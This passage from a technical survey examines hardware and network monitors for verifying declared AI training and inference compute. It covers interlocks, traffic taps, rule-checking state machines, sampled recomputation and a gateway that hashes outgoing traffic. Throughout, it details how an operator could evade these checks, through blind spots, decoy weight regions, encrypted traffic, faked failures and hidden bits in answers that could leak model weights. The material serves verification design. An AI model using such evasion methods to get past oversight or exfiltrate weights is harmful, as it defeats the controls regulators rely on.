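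Because an interlock sits on the data path, it slows the accelerator when it falls behind, whereas a passive monitor loses records. An interlock at the HBM interface has to handle far more data than one on PCIe, with less room for delay, and may need an upgrade whenever the accelerator gets faster. Petrie and Aarne suggest a simpler version that reads the buffer and leaves the encryption to other hardware. Ansari points out that concentrating enforcement in one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an answer to how much this would reduce performance.

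Petrie and Aarne's preferred retrofit puts the interlock in the network card. Large cloud companies have their own hardware and software for managing networks, and replacing them would probably be possible but expensive. In an NVL72 rack, such an interlock would also fall short of the original idea, because data can also enter through NVLink.

Integrated hardware would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would need 1 to 4 years to add it to all leading accelerators. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if a manufacturer began work in October 2026, it would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. The second stage would take longer if growth in computing power slowed, because old chips would stay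 competitive for longer. Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment by 2027, in time for a wave of new data centres, but integrated hardware would miss that date even on their most optimistic estimate.

### Blind spots

Wherever the monitor sits, it misses computation that moves no data past it. For example, a kernel could load a small matrix into registers and on-chip memory, multiply it by itself a million times and write out one result, and even a monitor at the HBM interface would record almost no traffic.

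This is a serious problem for counting operations but less of one for detecting large models. Training takes about 16 bytes per weight, so the H100's 50-megabyte shared cache can hold what is needed to train a model of about 3 million weights. A model with 405 billion weights has to keep reading them from HBM. A monitor at the chip's edge would miss more, because the 80 gigabytes of HBM on one H100 are enough to train a model of about 5 billion weights without any weights or gradients leaving the chip.

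How much this matters depends on how much computing power lies behind the monitor. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, one H100 would need almost 800 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and 72 of them would need about 11 years. Newer GPUs are faster, but a blind spot the size of a rack is still tolerable for enforcing the European threshold, provided the Prover cannot secretly combine many racks. Cankaya notes that Google's pods, by contrast, can exceed 9,000 accelerators, all connected without using the network between pods, so a tap on that network could miss an entire frontier training run. Even at H100 speed, 9,000 accelerators would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

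A Prover could also send data around the monitor. Besides NVLink, an NVL72 rack has a network to other racks, another to the internet and stored data, and a third for managing the hardware. Data centres vary in how they arrange and combine these, so the Verifier has to trace every route and make sure each has a monitor. Separate physical networks make this easier. Petrie and Aarne also mention secret bridge devices that join two supposedly separate clusters. An interlock is safer against this if it is the only way in, but someone has to inspect the hardware to confirm that.

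If traffic is encrypted, a monitor without the key can record the size and timing of messages and usually their endpoints, but it cannot tell gradients from users' conversations by their contents. Cankaya expects this to be manageable at the edge of the data centre, where traffic has often already been decrypted. For encrypted internal links, the Prover could keep the keys and give them to a secure checking facility once they were no longer in use. This does not work if the keys are stored in confidential computing hardware where even the operator cannot read them.

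The interlock avoids part of this problem by handling the encryption itself. But a Prover could still encrypt data inside the accelerator before it reached the interlock. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic takes only about 3% of an H100's computing power. The interlock would then record meaningless bytes, although it might also capture the kernel that encrypted them.

### What internal traffic reveals about a model

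Research on stealing models gives some idea of how much a monitor could learn from traffic. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) showed that an attacker could work out the structure of a convolutional neural network from memory traffic inside an accelerator. These networks recognise images by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, over an input. The attacker wants the number and size of the filters in each layer, among other details.

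An earlier attack used only the traffic between the accelerator and main memory. That traffic reveals how much data each layer reads and writes, but different network structures can produce the same totals. For the network AlexNet, the attack left 24 possible structures.

A very small layer that Weerasena and Mishra use as an illustration shows why. Its input is a 5 × 5 grid with two channels, and its single filter covers 2 × 2 positions, so the accelerator reads 50 input numbers and 8 weights and writes 16 results. Four filters that each cover one position and move four positions at a time would also use 8 weights and give 16 results. An attacker who knew only the three totals could not tell these layers apart.

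Weerasena and Mishra's attack also uses traffic inside the accelerator, between a shared buffer and a grid of processing elements that do the arithmetic. Neighbouring elements can pass inputs to each other instead of reading them again. With the 2 × 2 filter, the next step needs only one new input from the buffer, because the elements already have the rest. The one-position filters do not overlap, so each step needs entirely new inputs. The number of reads per step therefore distinguishes two layers that look identical from main memory. Weerasena and Mishra modelled two common accelerator designs, one that keeps weights in place and one that keeps running totals in place, and report recovering the full structure of LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2.

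These are small networks that run one layer at a time on chips for phones and sensors. A language model spread over thousands of GPUs would be much harder to reconstruct, and the attack covers only inference. But a Verifier has an easier task than an attacker, because it starts with a declared structure and only has to check whether the traffic fits. Weerasena and Mishra also cite an attack that recovered networks by snooping on memory events inside a GPU, and another that worked during training because the same layers kept recurring.

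The Prover has reason to worry about monitors, because raw records of a chip's internal traffic could reveal the design of an unreleased model to a competitor or a foreign government. Petrie and Aarne would therefore keep the data on the device and let the guarantee processor release only a signed result. With network taps, the Verifier could receive just hashes and timestamps while the Prover keeps the contents. As a further check, Cankaya would let the Prover put its own splitter on the tap's output to see every bit the Verifier receives.

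### Prototypes

So far, prototypes have come mainly from the positions that are easiest to reach. The 2024 flexHEG memo expressed hope for convincing prototype chips by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still listed on-chip metering among ideas without working prototypes. One FlexHEG prototype exists, but it measures an accelerator's power use from outside, at high resolution. Power readings are hard to fake without altering the hardware and could help confirm other evidence, but they contain no commands, addresses or data.

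Network taps are further along in development. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that Ulyssean built a prototype with physical taps in 2025 and that the engineering company Amodo Design built another in 2026. Amodo also tested a device that limits the bandwidth of a whole server tray.

Amodo Design's later *Network Traffic Hashing* describes an attempt to hash artificial traffic on a 400-gigabit link as fast as it arrived. Using algorithms that rely on a secret key, a server with 32 processor cores kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but not when they were 512 bytes or shorter. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. A server on every link would also take up a lot of space. Amodo tried a more compact option, Nvidia's BlueField-3 network processor, but its encryption hardware reached only about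 162 gigabits a second because each packet had to cross its memory twice. The company plans to try FPGAs next.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype measures only the volume of messages, not their contents. They ran it on two servers with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each, joined by a 100-gigabit link. Training language models sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to a false alarm, peaking at 700 kilobytes a second when the proposed limit was 1 megabyte a second. Loading a model exceeded the limit every time, so a working system would need an exception for it.

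They also tried to get around the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for long periods before exchanging updates. Exchanging updates every 500 steps cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the exchanges, which came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. Sending the updates slowly enough to stay under the limit would take a very long time for a large model. At 1 megabyte a second, sending 810 gigabytes once takes more than nine days.

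Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the prototype is easy to cheat because it is software running on the Prover's own servers. It takes a reading every 15 seconds and covers only the links that their tests used. They did not test either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning that updates only a small share of the weights, and both need much less communication than ordinary training.

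## Checking the order of transactions against rules

The simplest way for a monitor to check traffic is to test it against rules. Some rules apply to a single transaction, such as a ban on writing to certain addresses. Others apply to the order of transactions. For example, memory should not return data before a block requests it, and an optimiser should not rewrite the weights before the accelerators have combined their gradients. A sequence check tests whether transactions occur in an order that the rules or the declaration allow.

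### Rules as state machines

A sequence check is usually a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a list of permitted transitions between them. If an event matches a permitted transition from the current state, the machine moves to the next state. Otherwise, it raises an alarm. The circuit needs to store only its current state, so it stays small however much traffic it monitors.

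The machine below would suit a declared training run in which several groups of accelerators train copies of one model. It follows a single block of weights, such as a layer.

| Current state | Permitted event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Weights current | Chip reads the weights | Weights current |
| Weights current | Chip writes a gradient for them | Gradient written |
| Gradient written | Chip reads the weights or adds to the gradient | Gradient written |
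| Gradient written | Accelerators combine their gradients | Gradient combined |
| Gradient combined | Optimiser rewrites the weights | Weights current |

Any other event raises an alarm. For example, if the chip rewrote the weights without a new gradient, the operator might be restoring a saved copy after a crash, or the Prover might be bringing in weights from an undeclared run. Each event in the table stands for many memory transactions, so the monitor would need labelled addresses to recognise a gradient write or a weight update.

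*Defining and Enforcing Hardware Security Requirements* (Bilzor, 2011), a doctoral dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes a way to generate such circuits from written rules. Bilzor rewrote requirements from the manuals of OpenRISC, an open-source processor, as ten rules in a formal language, then used a program to turn each rule into a state machine and then a circuit. One rule was that the processor may switch from user mode to the more privileged supervisor mode only after a reset or an exception (an interruption that hands control to the operating system). Each state machine needed at most five states. Together, they added 0.03% to the number of logic gates in the design and did not slow its clock.

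To test the rules, Bilzor hid three malicious changes in the design. A particular instruction gave an ordinary program supervisor privileges, a text message made the chip copy memory out through a serial port, and the word "Shutdown" in a network packet froze the processor. In simulation, the checkers raised no alarms until Bilzor triggered the changes. They then caught the privilege change and the leak but missed the freeze, because the manuals do not limit how long a reset may last. Bilzor designed both the attacks and the rules, and knew beforehand that some of the attacks would break the rules. The experiment therefore demonstrates the method but does not measure how many attacks it would catch in practice.

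The missed attack matters most for declarations. Bilzor permitted everything that the manuals did not forbid, and a Verifier who did the same with a declaration would let through anything the declaration left out. The table above instead forbids everything it does not list. That closes the gap, but every omission from the list then causes a false alarm on honest work.

The wording of a rule also matters. According to the OpenRISC manual, supervisor mode can access certain debugging registers, but the manual doesn't specify whether user mode can too, so Bilzor had to add the word "only" for the rule to forbid anything. That kind of ambiguity is accidental in a processor's manual, but a Prover drafting its own declaration might introduce it on purpose.

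### Time limits

A monitor may be unable to detect violations of a rule that has no deadline. For example, if the rule is that a processor must eventually resume work after a reset, the monitor never has grounds for an alarm, because a frozen processor might still resume in the next clock cycle. Bilzor, drawing on earlier theoretical work, explains that a monitor can enforce only rules whose violation becomes certain after a finite time. Adding a deadline solves the problem, for instance by requiring the processor to resume within 100 clock cycles.

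Deadlines would also limit the time available for hidden work on an accelerator. If a declared matrix multiplication takes one millisecond and the next command arrives after five, the chip has had four milliseconds to do something else. But honestly declared jobs often wait for data or slower chips, so a Verifier could not make the deadlines too tight.

A monitor of this kind cannot check some policies, even with a deadline, and Bilzor gives restrictions on information flow as an example. Whether information from one place influenced another depends on what would have happened if that information had been different, and a monitor observes only what did happen. By the same reasoning, a rule could ban a cluster from importing outside data, but it could not establish that imported data contain nothing learned by an undeclared model.

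### Address ranges

An address rule specifies which parts of the chip may read or write a range of addresses, and often when. *Security Assurance for System-on-Chip Designs With Untrusted IPs* (Basak, Bhunia and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a block B that must not access the first 16 registers of block A while A is doing a sensitive computation. A small circuit around A reports when the computation starts. If B then tries to access one of those registers, another circuit around B reports the attempt and a central controller blocks it.

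The rule fails if the report is false. In Basak and colleagues' attack, a hardware Trojan in B reports a request for register 28 to the checking circuit but sends A a request for register 7. The controller compares 28 with the limit and lifts the block, and B reads the secret. The Trojan can be very small, because shifting the binary digits of 7 two places to the left gives 28. Basak and colleagues present this as a weakness of their earlier design, which assumed that the blocks were trustworthy, and propose a new architecture to deal with it.

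An accelerator has a similar weak point in its translation of virtual addresses into physical ones. If the Prover's software controls the translation, it can declare one address range as the weights and keep the real weights elsewhere. A monitor should therefore read addresses directly from the memory bus and check the translation table independently.

### Checking instructions as a processor fetches them

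Palumbo and Salvador (2025), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules*, built a checker that combines an address rule with a test of content. It sits between a small RISC-V processor and its main memory and monitors each instruction the processor fetches. It is designed to catch a Trojan in the processor, bus or memory that makes the processor run unauthorised code.

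When someone installs a program, the checker calculates a few check bits for each instruction, using the kind of error-correcting code used in memory, and stores them by address. While the program runs, it recalculates the bits for each fetched instruction and compares them with the stored ones. It does this in parallel with the fetch, so it does not delay the processor.

Palumbo and Salvador tested five programs of 216 to 4,466 instructions, with 10,000 randomly generated attacks and another 10,000 runs without attacks. The final checker combines a code calculated over all 32 bits of the instruction with another calculated over four groups of eight bits. It caught every attempt to fetch from outside the program and raised no false alarms. It missed an average of 0.166% of attacks that altered the instruction itself, although Palumbo and Salvador claim 100% detection in the abstract and conclusion.

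The checker misses some altered instructions because the check bits are shorter than the instruction, so an altered instruction can still match them. Random attacks rarely produce such an instruction, but an attacker who knew the code could choose one. A Verifier would want a cryptographic hash instead, which would take more circuitry than this very small checker. The checker used 72 look-up tables, the small configurable circuits that make up most of an FPGA's logic, equal to 0.47% of those in the processor. The processor kept its original clock speed of about 50 megahertz.

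The checker's larger limitation is that it checks each fetch without regard to earlier ones. Palumbo and Salvador acknowledge that a Trojan could defeat it by fetching legal instructions in the wrong order, or by fetching the same one forever. Each fetch matches its address, so none raises an alarm. An equivalent checker for kernels could help confirm that an accelerator loaded only declared code. But if the Prover ran a declared training kernel five times as often as declared, every load would still pass.

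### Rules about traffic statistics

Some attacks break no rule about individual transactions but change the overall pattern of traffic. Khalid, Hasan and colleagues (2019), in *SIMCom*, an early attempt to detect them, turned statistics into rules. SIMCom measures the following properties of a trusted block's normal communication:

- how much the number of packets it sends varies (the standard deviation);
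- whether busy periods tend to follow busy periods (the Hurst exponent, where 0.5 means no relationship);
- how many other blocks it communicates with, expressed as a probability.

During operation, SIMCom recalculates these figures and raises an alarm if any of them has changed by more than 10%. Khalid and colleagues chose this tolerance to allow for variations in manufacturing and operating conditions.

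Khalid and colleagues tested SIMCom on three small systems, using Trojans from the public library Trust-Hub. On the simplest system, the standard deviation was normally 18.8 and the Hurst exponent 0.694. One Trojan blocked all communication and reduced both to zero. They give figures for five other Trojans. With these, the Hurst exponent stayed between 0.639 and 0.704, within its permitted range of 0.625 to 0.763, and the probability did not change. The standard deviation fell to between 14.5 and 15.0 and, based on these averages, was the only measure that would have raised an alarm.

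On the two larger systems, SIMCom's accuracy was about 99%. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 90%, because a Trojan was active in only 1,000 of the 10,000 observations. A comparison with an earlier checker, whose rules covered only what the chip was supposed to do, is better evidence that SIMCom works. The earlier checker failed completely on most of the Trojans that leaked data from an encryption block, because the block still worked correctly. SIMCom added less than 1% to the chip area and power of the most complex system. This overhead rises with the number of communication channels, and sharing one monitor among many channels reduces it but makes detection less accurate.

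SIMCom cannot detect an attack that leaves communication unchanged, and the traffic tolerance could let a Prover hide some computation. If a 10% tolerance allowed 10% of the computation to go undeclared, a hidden run on the 10,000-chip cluster described earlier would reach the European threshold in about four months.

### A neural network on the bus

In *IMS*, Foudhaili, Rencber and colleagues (2026) replaced hand-written rules with a small neural network. Their monitor watches AXI, a protocol that many systems-on-chip use for communication between blocks. They argue that address rules miss attacks that misuse other fields in a transaction's header, and that simple hand-written rules handle legitimate-looking traffic poorly.

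Foudhaili and colleagues recorded 16,383 normal transactions on a RISC-V chip running Linux and generated 3,242 malicious ones. The attacks included transfers of illegal length, duplicate transaction numbers, and floods of requests marked top priority, all of which can make the chip stall. Their neural network has two layers of 32 neurons and labels each transaction normal or malicious. To fit it on an FPGA, they reduced the precision of its weights to eight bits and set about 80% of them to zero.

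They report 98.7% accuracy, at most 3% added latency, and 2.5 million checks a second. In a breakdown by type of attack, the monitor caught all 642 illegal transfer lengths and missed 49 of the 3,242 attacks overall. The breakdown covers every attack they generated, apparently including those used for training, so it probably overstates the monitor's accuracy. It also implies around 120 false alarms, or 0.7% of the normal transactions. On a bus carrying 2.5 million normal transactions a second, that rate would produce about 18,000 false alarms every second, so a Verifier would have to combine many results before accusing anyone.

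The delay before an alarm is less clear. Foudhaili and colleagues report that checking each transaction takes about 1.5 milliseconds. But at 2.5 million checks a second, the monitor would check about 3,900 transactions in that time, which is almost exactly the size of their test set. The 1.5 milliseconds may therefore be the time to check the whole set.

The network occupies 20,841 look-up tables, 9.04% of those on a fairly large FPGA. That is nearly 300 times as many as Palumbo and Salvador's checker and more than their entire processor, which has 15,314. For some of these attacks, the extra circuitry buys little. A circuit that compares the transfer length with the legal maximum would catch every illegal one and never raise a false alarm. A neural network is more useful where nobody can write down the rule, but this one learned from labelled attacks, and Foudhaili and colleagues leave unfamiliar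 attacks to future work. (A one-class model, fitted only to permitted behaviour, does not need examples of attacks.)

### A rule for the memory that holds the weights

A simple address rule could separate inference from ordinary training. For example, a model's 7 billion weights, at 16 bits each, occupy 14 gigabytes of HBM. The Prover declares inference and labels this region as weights.

The rule needs two states. In the loading state, the chip may write to the region. When loading ends, the machine moves to the serving state, where the chip may only read the region and any write raises an alarm.

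Full training rewrites all 14 gigabytes of weights at every update, which takes about 5 milliseconds at 3 terabytes a second. The H100's cache is far too small to hide these writes from a monitor at the HBM interface.

These writes take up a tiny share of training time. With a million tokens per update, each update takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 4.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At 16 bytes a weight, training needs 112 gigabytes of memory, and so at least two H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second each, two chips would compute for about 52 seconds and then each spend 2.3 milliseconds writing its half of the weights. A monitor that averaged traffic over a minute would barely register the writes, but one that applied the rule to every transaction would catch the first. Even a monitor that checked one randomly chosen millisecond in every second would have a 50% chance of catching an update within about three hours.

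Operators replace their models, so the rule has to allow a return to the loading state after a new declaration. A Prover might then declare every training update as a replacement. In this example, that would mean about 1,650 replacements a day, which a simple limit on daily replacements would prevent.

These checks depend on true labels. The Prover could label a decoy region and keep the real weights elsewhere, and the monitor would record no forbidden writes. A rule about reads would help. A dense model reads all its weights in every forward pass, so if the cluster produces answers while the labelled region is idle, the label is false. The Prover could respond by reading the decoy unnecessarily. Each full read would take about 5 milliseconds of memory time, but arithmetic usually limits training speed more than memory does, so the extra reads might barely slow training.

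The Prover could also train a second copy in working memory, as described earlier. On a server with eight H100s, this would use 18% of the 626 gigabytes that inference leaves for stored conversations and other working data. The Verifier could also ask for a label on the conversation store. A chip normally writes each entry there once and then only reads it. Training would break that pattern by rewriting the same memory at every update, unless the Prover moved the data to new addresses each time.

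The rule also misses fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed. In low-rank adaptation, a common method of this kind, the developer adds pairs of thin matrices to the model and trains only those. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a typical pair might be one matrix with 8 columns and one with 8 rows, which adds 65,536 weights to the original 16.8 million. At that ratio, the 7-billion-parameter model would gain about 27 million trainable weights, which need about 440 megabytes of memory during training.

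The computation is still large because the backward pass has to go through the fixed weights to reach the added ones. It skips only the calculation of gradients for the fixed weights, which reduces the arithmetic from about 6 FLOP per weight and token to about 4. A Prover could therefore do about two-thirds of the arithmetic of full training without breaking the rule.

An honest operator who has frozen some layers will also trigger a false alarm if the Verifier expects declared training to rewrite the whole region at every update. The declaration should list the parameters being trained, so that the monitor can check that the operator writes to those and no others.

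### Legal transactions that add up to forbidden work

Rules check the form of a transaction, not its purpose. *Resilient System-on-Chip Designs With NoC Fabrics* (Deb Nath, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in which a malicious block sends a large number of useless but valid packets. Together they fill the queues in the on-chip network and can bring the system to a halt. A monitor that checks packets one at a time would not flag any of them, because each one is valid.

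Compute limits also apply to totals, and a run that exceeds one consists entirely of ordinary reads, writes and gradient exchanges. The monitor could count weight updates, but it would need a time limit as well, because the compute per update depends on the number of tokens used. If each update of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model used 16 million tokens, it would take 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the run would pass the European threshold after about 257,000 updates, so the monitor could raise an alarm near that number. If the Prover used five times as many tokens per update, the run would pass the threshold after about 51,000 updates, with exactly the same writes to the weights each time. Each update would take about five times as long on the same chips, so a time limit could reveal the difference, but the Prover could try to explain the extra time as poor utilisation.

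No counter can detect the misuse of a model's outputs outside the monitored cluster. A Prover might follow every rule while running inference on a declared model, then use the billions of tokens the model produces to train a forbidden model elsewhere. The traffic would be the same as if customers had asked for those tokens.

Fern, San and colleagues showed in *Hardware Trojans in Incompletely Specified On-chip Bus Systems* that malicious blocks can communicate covertly over a bus without violating a standard set of protocol checks.

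### From small processors to accelerators

The designers of these monitors tested them on small processors. On an accelerator, the rate of transactions on HBM is much higher, and several of the designers' assumptions also fail.

Order is harder to define for an H100 than for a simple processor, which fetches instructions in a sequence that its program largely determines. An H100 divides a matrix multiplication among more than a hundred processing blocks, which may finish their tiles in a different order each time. A rule that fixed the order of individual reads would constantly raise false alarms. Larger phases can overlap too, because training software often starts exchanging gradients for some layers while the chip is still computing gradients for others. The state machine at the start of this section therefore follows one block of weights at a time. A large model would need many such machines,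 or one circuit that stored a state for each block.

Programs on AI accelerators also change more often. Palumbo and Salvador's checker learns a program of a few thousand instructions when someone installs it. Developers of AI models revise their kernels frequently, and compilers generate new ones for different matrix sizes. The Verifier would need a secure way to register each new kernel. Otherwise, the Prover could register whatever it wanted to run.

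Deb Nath and colleagues point out that sending every message between blocks to a central controller for approval would congest a large on-chip network. They instead place small units beside the blocks to make local decisions and leave only system-wide ones to the controller. In an accelerator cluster, a monitor on each chip could similarly enforce the ban on weight writes by itself, while checking a rule that all copies of a model must exchange gradients before an update would require reports from many chips.

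Writing a complete set of rules would be a huge task. Bilzor thought that one was very likely only for small, special-purpose designs and would probably cost too much for a general commercial processor, even in 2011. Engineers would also have to attach a checker everywhere the same signals appear, since an attack on an unchecked copy would go unnoticed. Checking a declaration about weights and updates takes far fewer rules than checking a whole processor, but the Verifier would still have to find every route to the memory that holds them.

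The biggest change is that, with a compute declaration, the chip's owner is the party under suspicion. On a system-on-chip, the owner wants the monitor to work, and the threat comes from a supplier who has hidden something in one of the blocks. Palumbo and Salvador trust the chip's design team and its manufacturer, and SIMCom needs at least one trusted block as its reference. A Trojan's circuits are fixed once the chip is made, but a Prover can rewrite its software after every alarm and, if it can get a monitored chip of its own, practise on it until the alarms stop.

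## Confirming declared work by recomputing samples

A Prover that practises long enough may produce traffic that passes every rule without doing the declared work. Suppose it declares a matrix multiplication for one layer of a model. The chip receives the right kernel, reads the declared weights and, a millisecond later, writes a block of the right size to the right address. But the block could contain numbers left over from an earlier job, and the chip could have spent that millisecond running a different model. Rules about addresses, order and volume do not check the values, so they cannot catch this. The Verifier has to redo the calculation and compare the answers. Redoing all the declared work would take a second cluster as large as the first, so the main proposals call for redoing only a random sample.

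### Recomputing on the chip

Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor recompute random parts of a declared operation's result and compare them with what the accelerator wrote. Ideally, the processor would match the speed of one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (the main processing blocks) on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. They think a slower processor could also work.

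A matrix multiplication is easy to check in pieces, because each number in the result depends on only one row and one column of the inputs. With *n* = 8,192, recomputing one number takes about 16,000 operations out of 1.1 × 10¹², and recomputing 3,200 numbers scattered across the result would take 0.005% of the arithmetic. The checks would add proportionally more memory traffic. A row and a column together occupy 33 kilobytes, so 3,200 checks would read about 105 megabytes, a quarter of the minimum that the multiplication itself has to move. But if the chip ran something else, nearly every number would be wrong, so the processor could check just a few numbers from each of many multiplications.

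The inputs have to stay in memory until the guarantee processor has read them, which could delay software that reuses memory quickly. The Prover must not learn which numbers the processor will check until the accelerator has written the result. Petrie and Aarne warn that the checks become difficult if the result depends on anything inside the accelerator that the guarantee processor cannot read or trust. They leave open how easily an attacker who could fake the memory readings could fake the whole compute graph. They estimate that developing the checks and a language for describing workloads would take about 20 person-years.

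A correct result does not show when the chip computed it. If the Prover declared the same job twice and copied the stored answer the second time, recomputation would confirm both declarations. The Verifier would therefore also have to check for repeated inputs.

### Memory snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea of recording a chip's state and auditing it later. The chip takes snapshots of its memory at random moments and stores a hash of each one in secure hardware. During an audit, the developer hands over the full snapshots and the auditor checks them against the hashes, so the developer can't invent a more innocent history afterwards. The developer also provides the code and input data that explain the changes between snapshots, and the auditor can rerun part of that work.

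Snapshots capture whatever is in memory, whether or not the Prover declared it, so they are useful for subgoal 2.A as well as 1.A, provided the Prover cannot predict or alter them.

Petrie and Aarne consider this approach fairly simple to build, but a manual audit could reveal trade secrets and take skilled engineers a long time. They suggest keeping the logs on site and opening them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or giving regulators access after a delay.

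### The Secure Gateway Device

Snapshots require trustworthy hardware or firmware on every chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording traffic at the edge of the data centre instead. Its Secure Gateway Device sits just behind the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, and every connection between the accelerators and the outside world must pass through it. The design is mainly for language models that answer customers' requests.

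An outgoing answer goes through the following steps.

1. Like the active tap described earlier, the device evens out the timing of packets and overwrites header fields, such as port numbers, that could carry hidden messages.
2. It hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends only the hash to the Verifier.
3. The Prover stores the contents and notes which requests and answers belong to each hash.
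4. Later, the Verifier chooses a hash to challenge. The Prover sends the matching data to a protected facility, which reruns the model, rebuilds the packets and checks that they give the same hash.

Whoever chose the replacement values in the first step could use them to send messages. Prover and Verifier therefore each commit to random numbers before revealing them, and the device combines the two sets. Optical splitters let both parties check the device's output, so neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

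In one example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. Two answers of 120 and 70 tokens are sent one after the other. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the facility needs both requests to reproduce it. Covering more packets per hash means fewer hashes to store but more work to replay. Reproducing a single hash for a month of traffic would require a month of recomputation.

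At the other extreme, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that hashed every token separately would produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year. The Prover would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of messages, most of it formatting around each token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that disks for those messages would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

Very small groups could also expose the Prover's secrets. If a hash covered one token in a predictable wrapper, the Verifier could hash each of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens in that wrapper to find the match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together.

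The device is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, but it does not stop the Prover from running that work. Short messages could also still get out. For example, a Prover could send a message by faking hardware failures and choosing where each one cuts off an answer. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could send about a kilobit a day this way without exceeding the normal failure rate.

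Cankaya and colleagues' design leaves several jobs to others, including replaying the work, deciding whether the declared work was legal, and guarding other routes out of the building. It also does not limit secret messages coming in or record traffic between accelerators. Nobody has yet built the device. A software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

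### How many samples are enough

Suppose a fraction *p* of the Prover's records is false. A record chosen at random is honest with probability 1 − *p*. If the Verifier chooses *k* records independently, they are all honest with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of finding at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of the records are false and the Verifier checks 3,200. The probability that none of the 3,200 is false is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the Verifier has a 96% chance of catching the Prover. A Prover who misreported at this rate would escape two such audits about once in 600 attempts.

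To catch misreporting in a fraction *p* of the records with 95% probability, the Verifier needs about 3/*p* checks, whether there are a million records or a trillion. But a larger cluster can do more secret computing with the same fraction. If misreporting 0.1% of the records hid 0.1% of the computing, the 10,000-chip cluster described earlier would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in secret. A cluster of a million such chips would need only about four months, so the Verifier would have to look for a smaller fraction.

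The formula assumes that the Verifier chooses samples at random after the Prover has committed to its records. If the Prover could predict the choice, it could falsify only the records that won't be checked. The Verifier also has to treat missing data as suspicious, because otherwise the Prover could escape a challenge by claiming to have lost the data.

Complete records matter just as much. If a hidden run leaves no record, the Verifier has no hash to challenge, and no number of successful replays would reveal the run. For hashed traffic, the gateway therefore has to cover every route out. For snapshots, *p* is the share of chip time that the hidden work occupies, because that is the probability that a snapshot of a random chip at a random moment catches it. If hidden work took up 5% of chip time, 59 snapshots would catch it with 95% probability.

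Records also differ in size. A Prover could describe an entire hidden training run in one false record among a million honest ones, and 3,200 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of finding it. Choosing records in proportion to the chip time they claim would fix this, since a record that claimed a large share of the cluster's chip time would very likely be checked.

Finally, the formula assumes that every check gives the right answer. If replay detected only half of the false records sampled, the 96% would fall to 80%. Honest records can also fail the check. If one in 10,000 did, an audit of 3,200 records would have a 27% chance of producing at least one false accusation.

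### Why an honest replay may not match

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258.

An accelerator may add thousands of products for each number in a result. The order in which it adds them can depend on the kernel, the type of GPU and the number of requests that the chip processes together. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia does not specify several details of its matrix units, including how they round and in what order they add. The same model can therefore give different answers on different GPUs, even with the same input and random seed. In generated text, one changed token can alter everything that follows.

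The Verifier could allow for small differences. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) have the provider declare the model, its numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed for its random choices. The Verifier runs each request and its claimed answer through the model, measures how far the answer departs from the model's predictions, and decides whether rounding alone could explain the difference. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in a network. The provider could instead give a cryptographic proof that the arithmetic was correct, but according to *TAO*, such proofs are still orders of magnitude too slow for realistic models.

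Tolerances let the Prover hide information in the answers, for instance by choosing between two tokens that would both pass. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the Prover could hide about 0.1 bits per token, based on tests by Rinberg and colleagues (2025) with the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B. That is less than 0.5% of the maximum a token could carry. But 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could still leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3 weights in under two days. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the Prover controls every answer. Even so, the earlier guess that an active tap would let through only 100 bits a second is realistic only if replay leaves the Prover almost no room to hide information.

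*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes a limit of 0.01%, to stop developers from secretly exporting answers that a model generated for reinforcement learning. If both percentages measure the same thing, the tolerance would have to be about 50 times tighter. Even then, the same large cluster could export the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a second, so whether 0.01% is strict enough would depend on the cluster's size.

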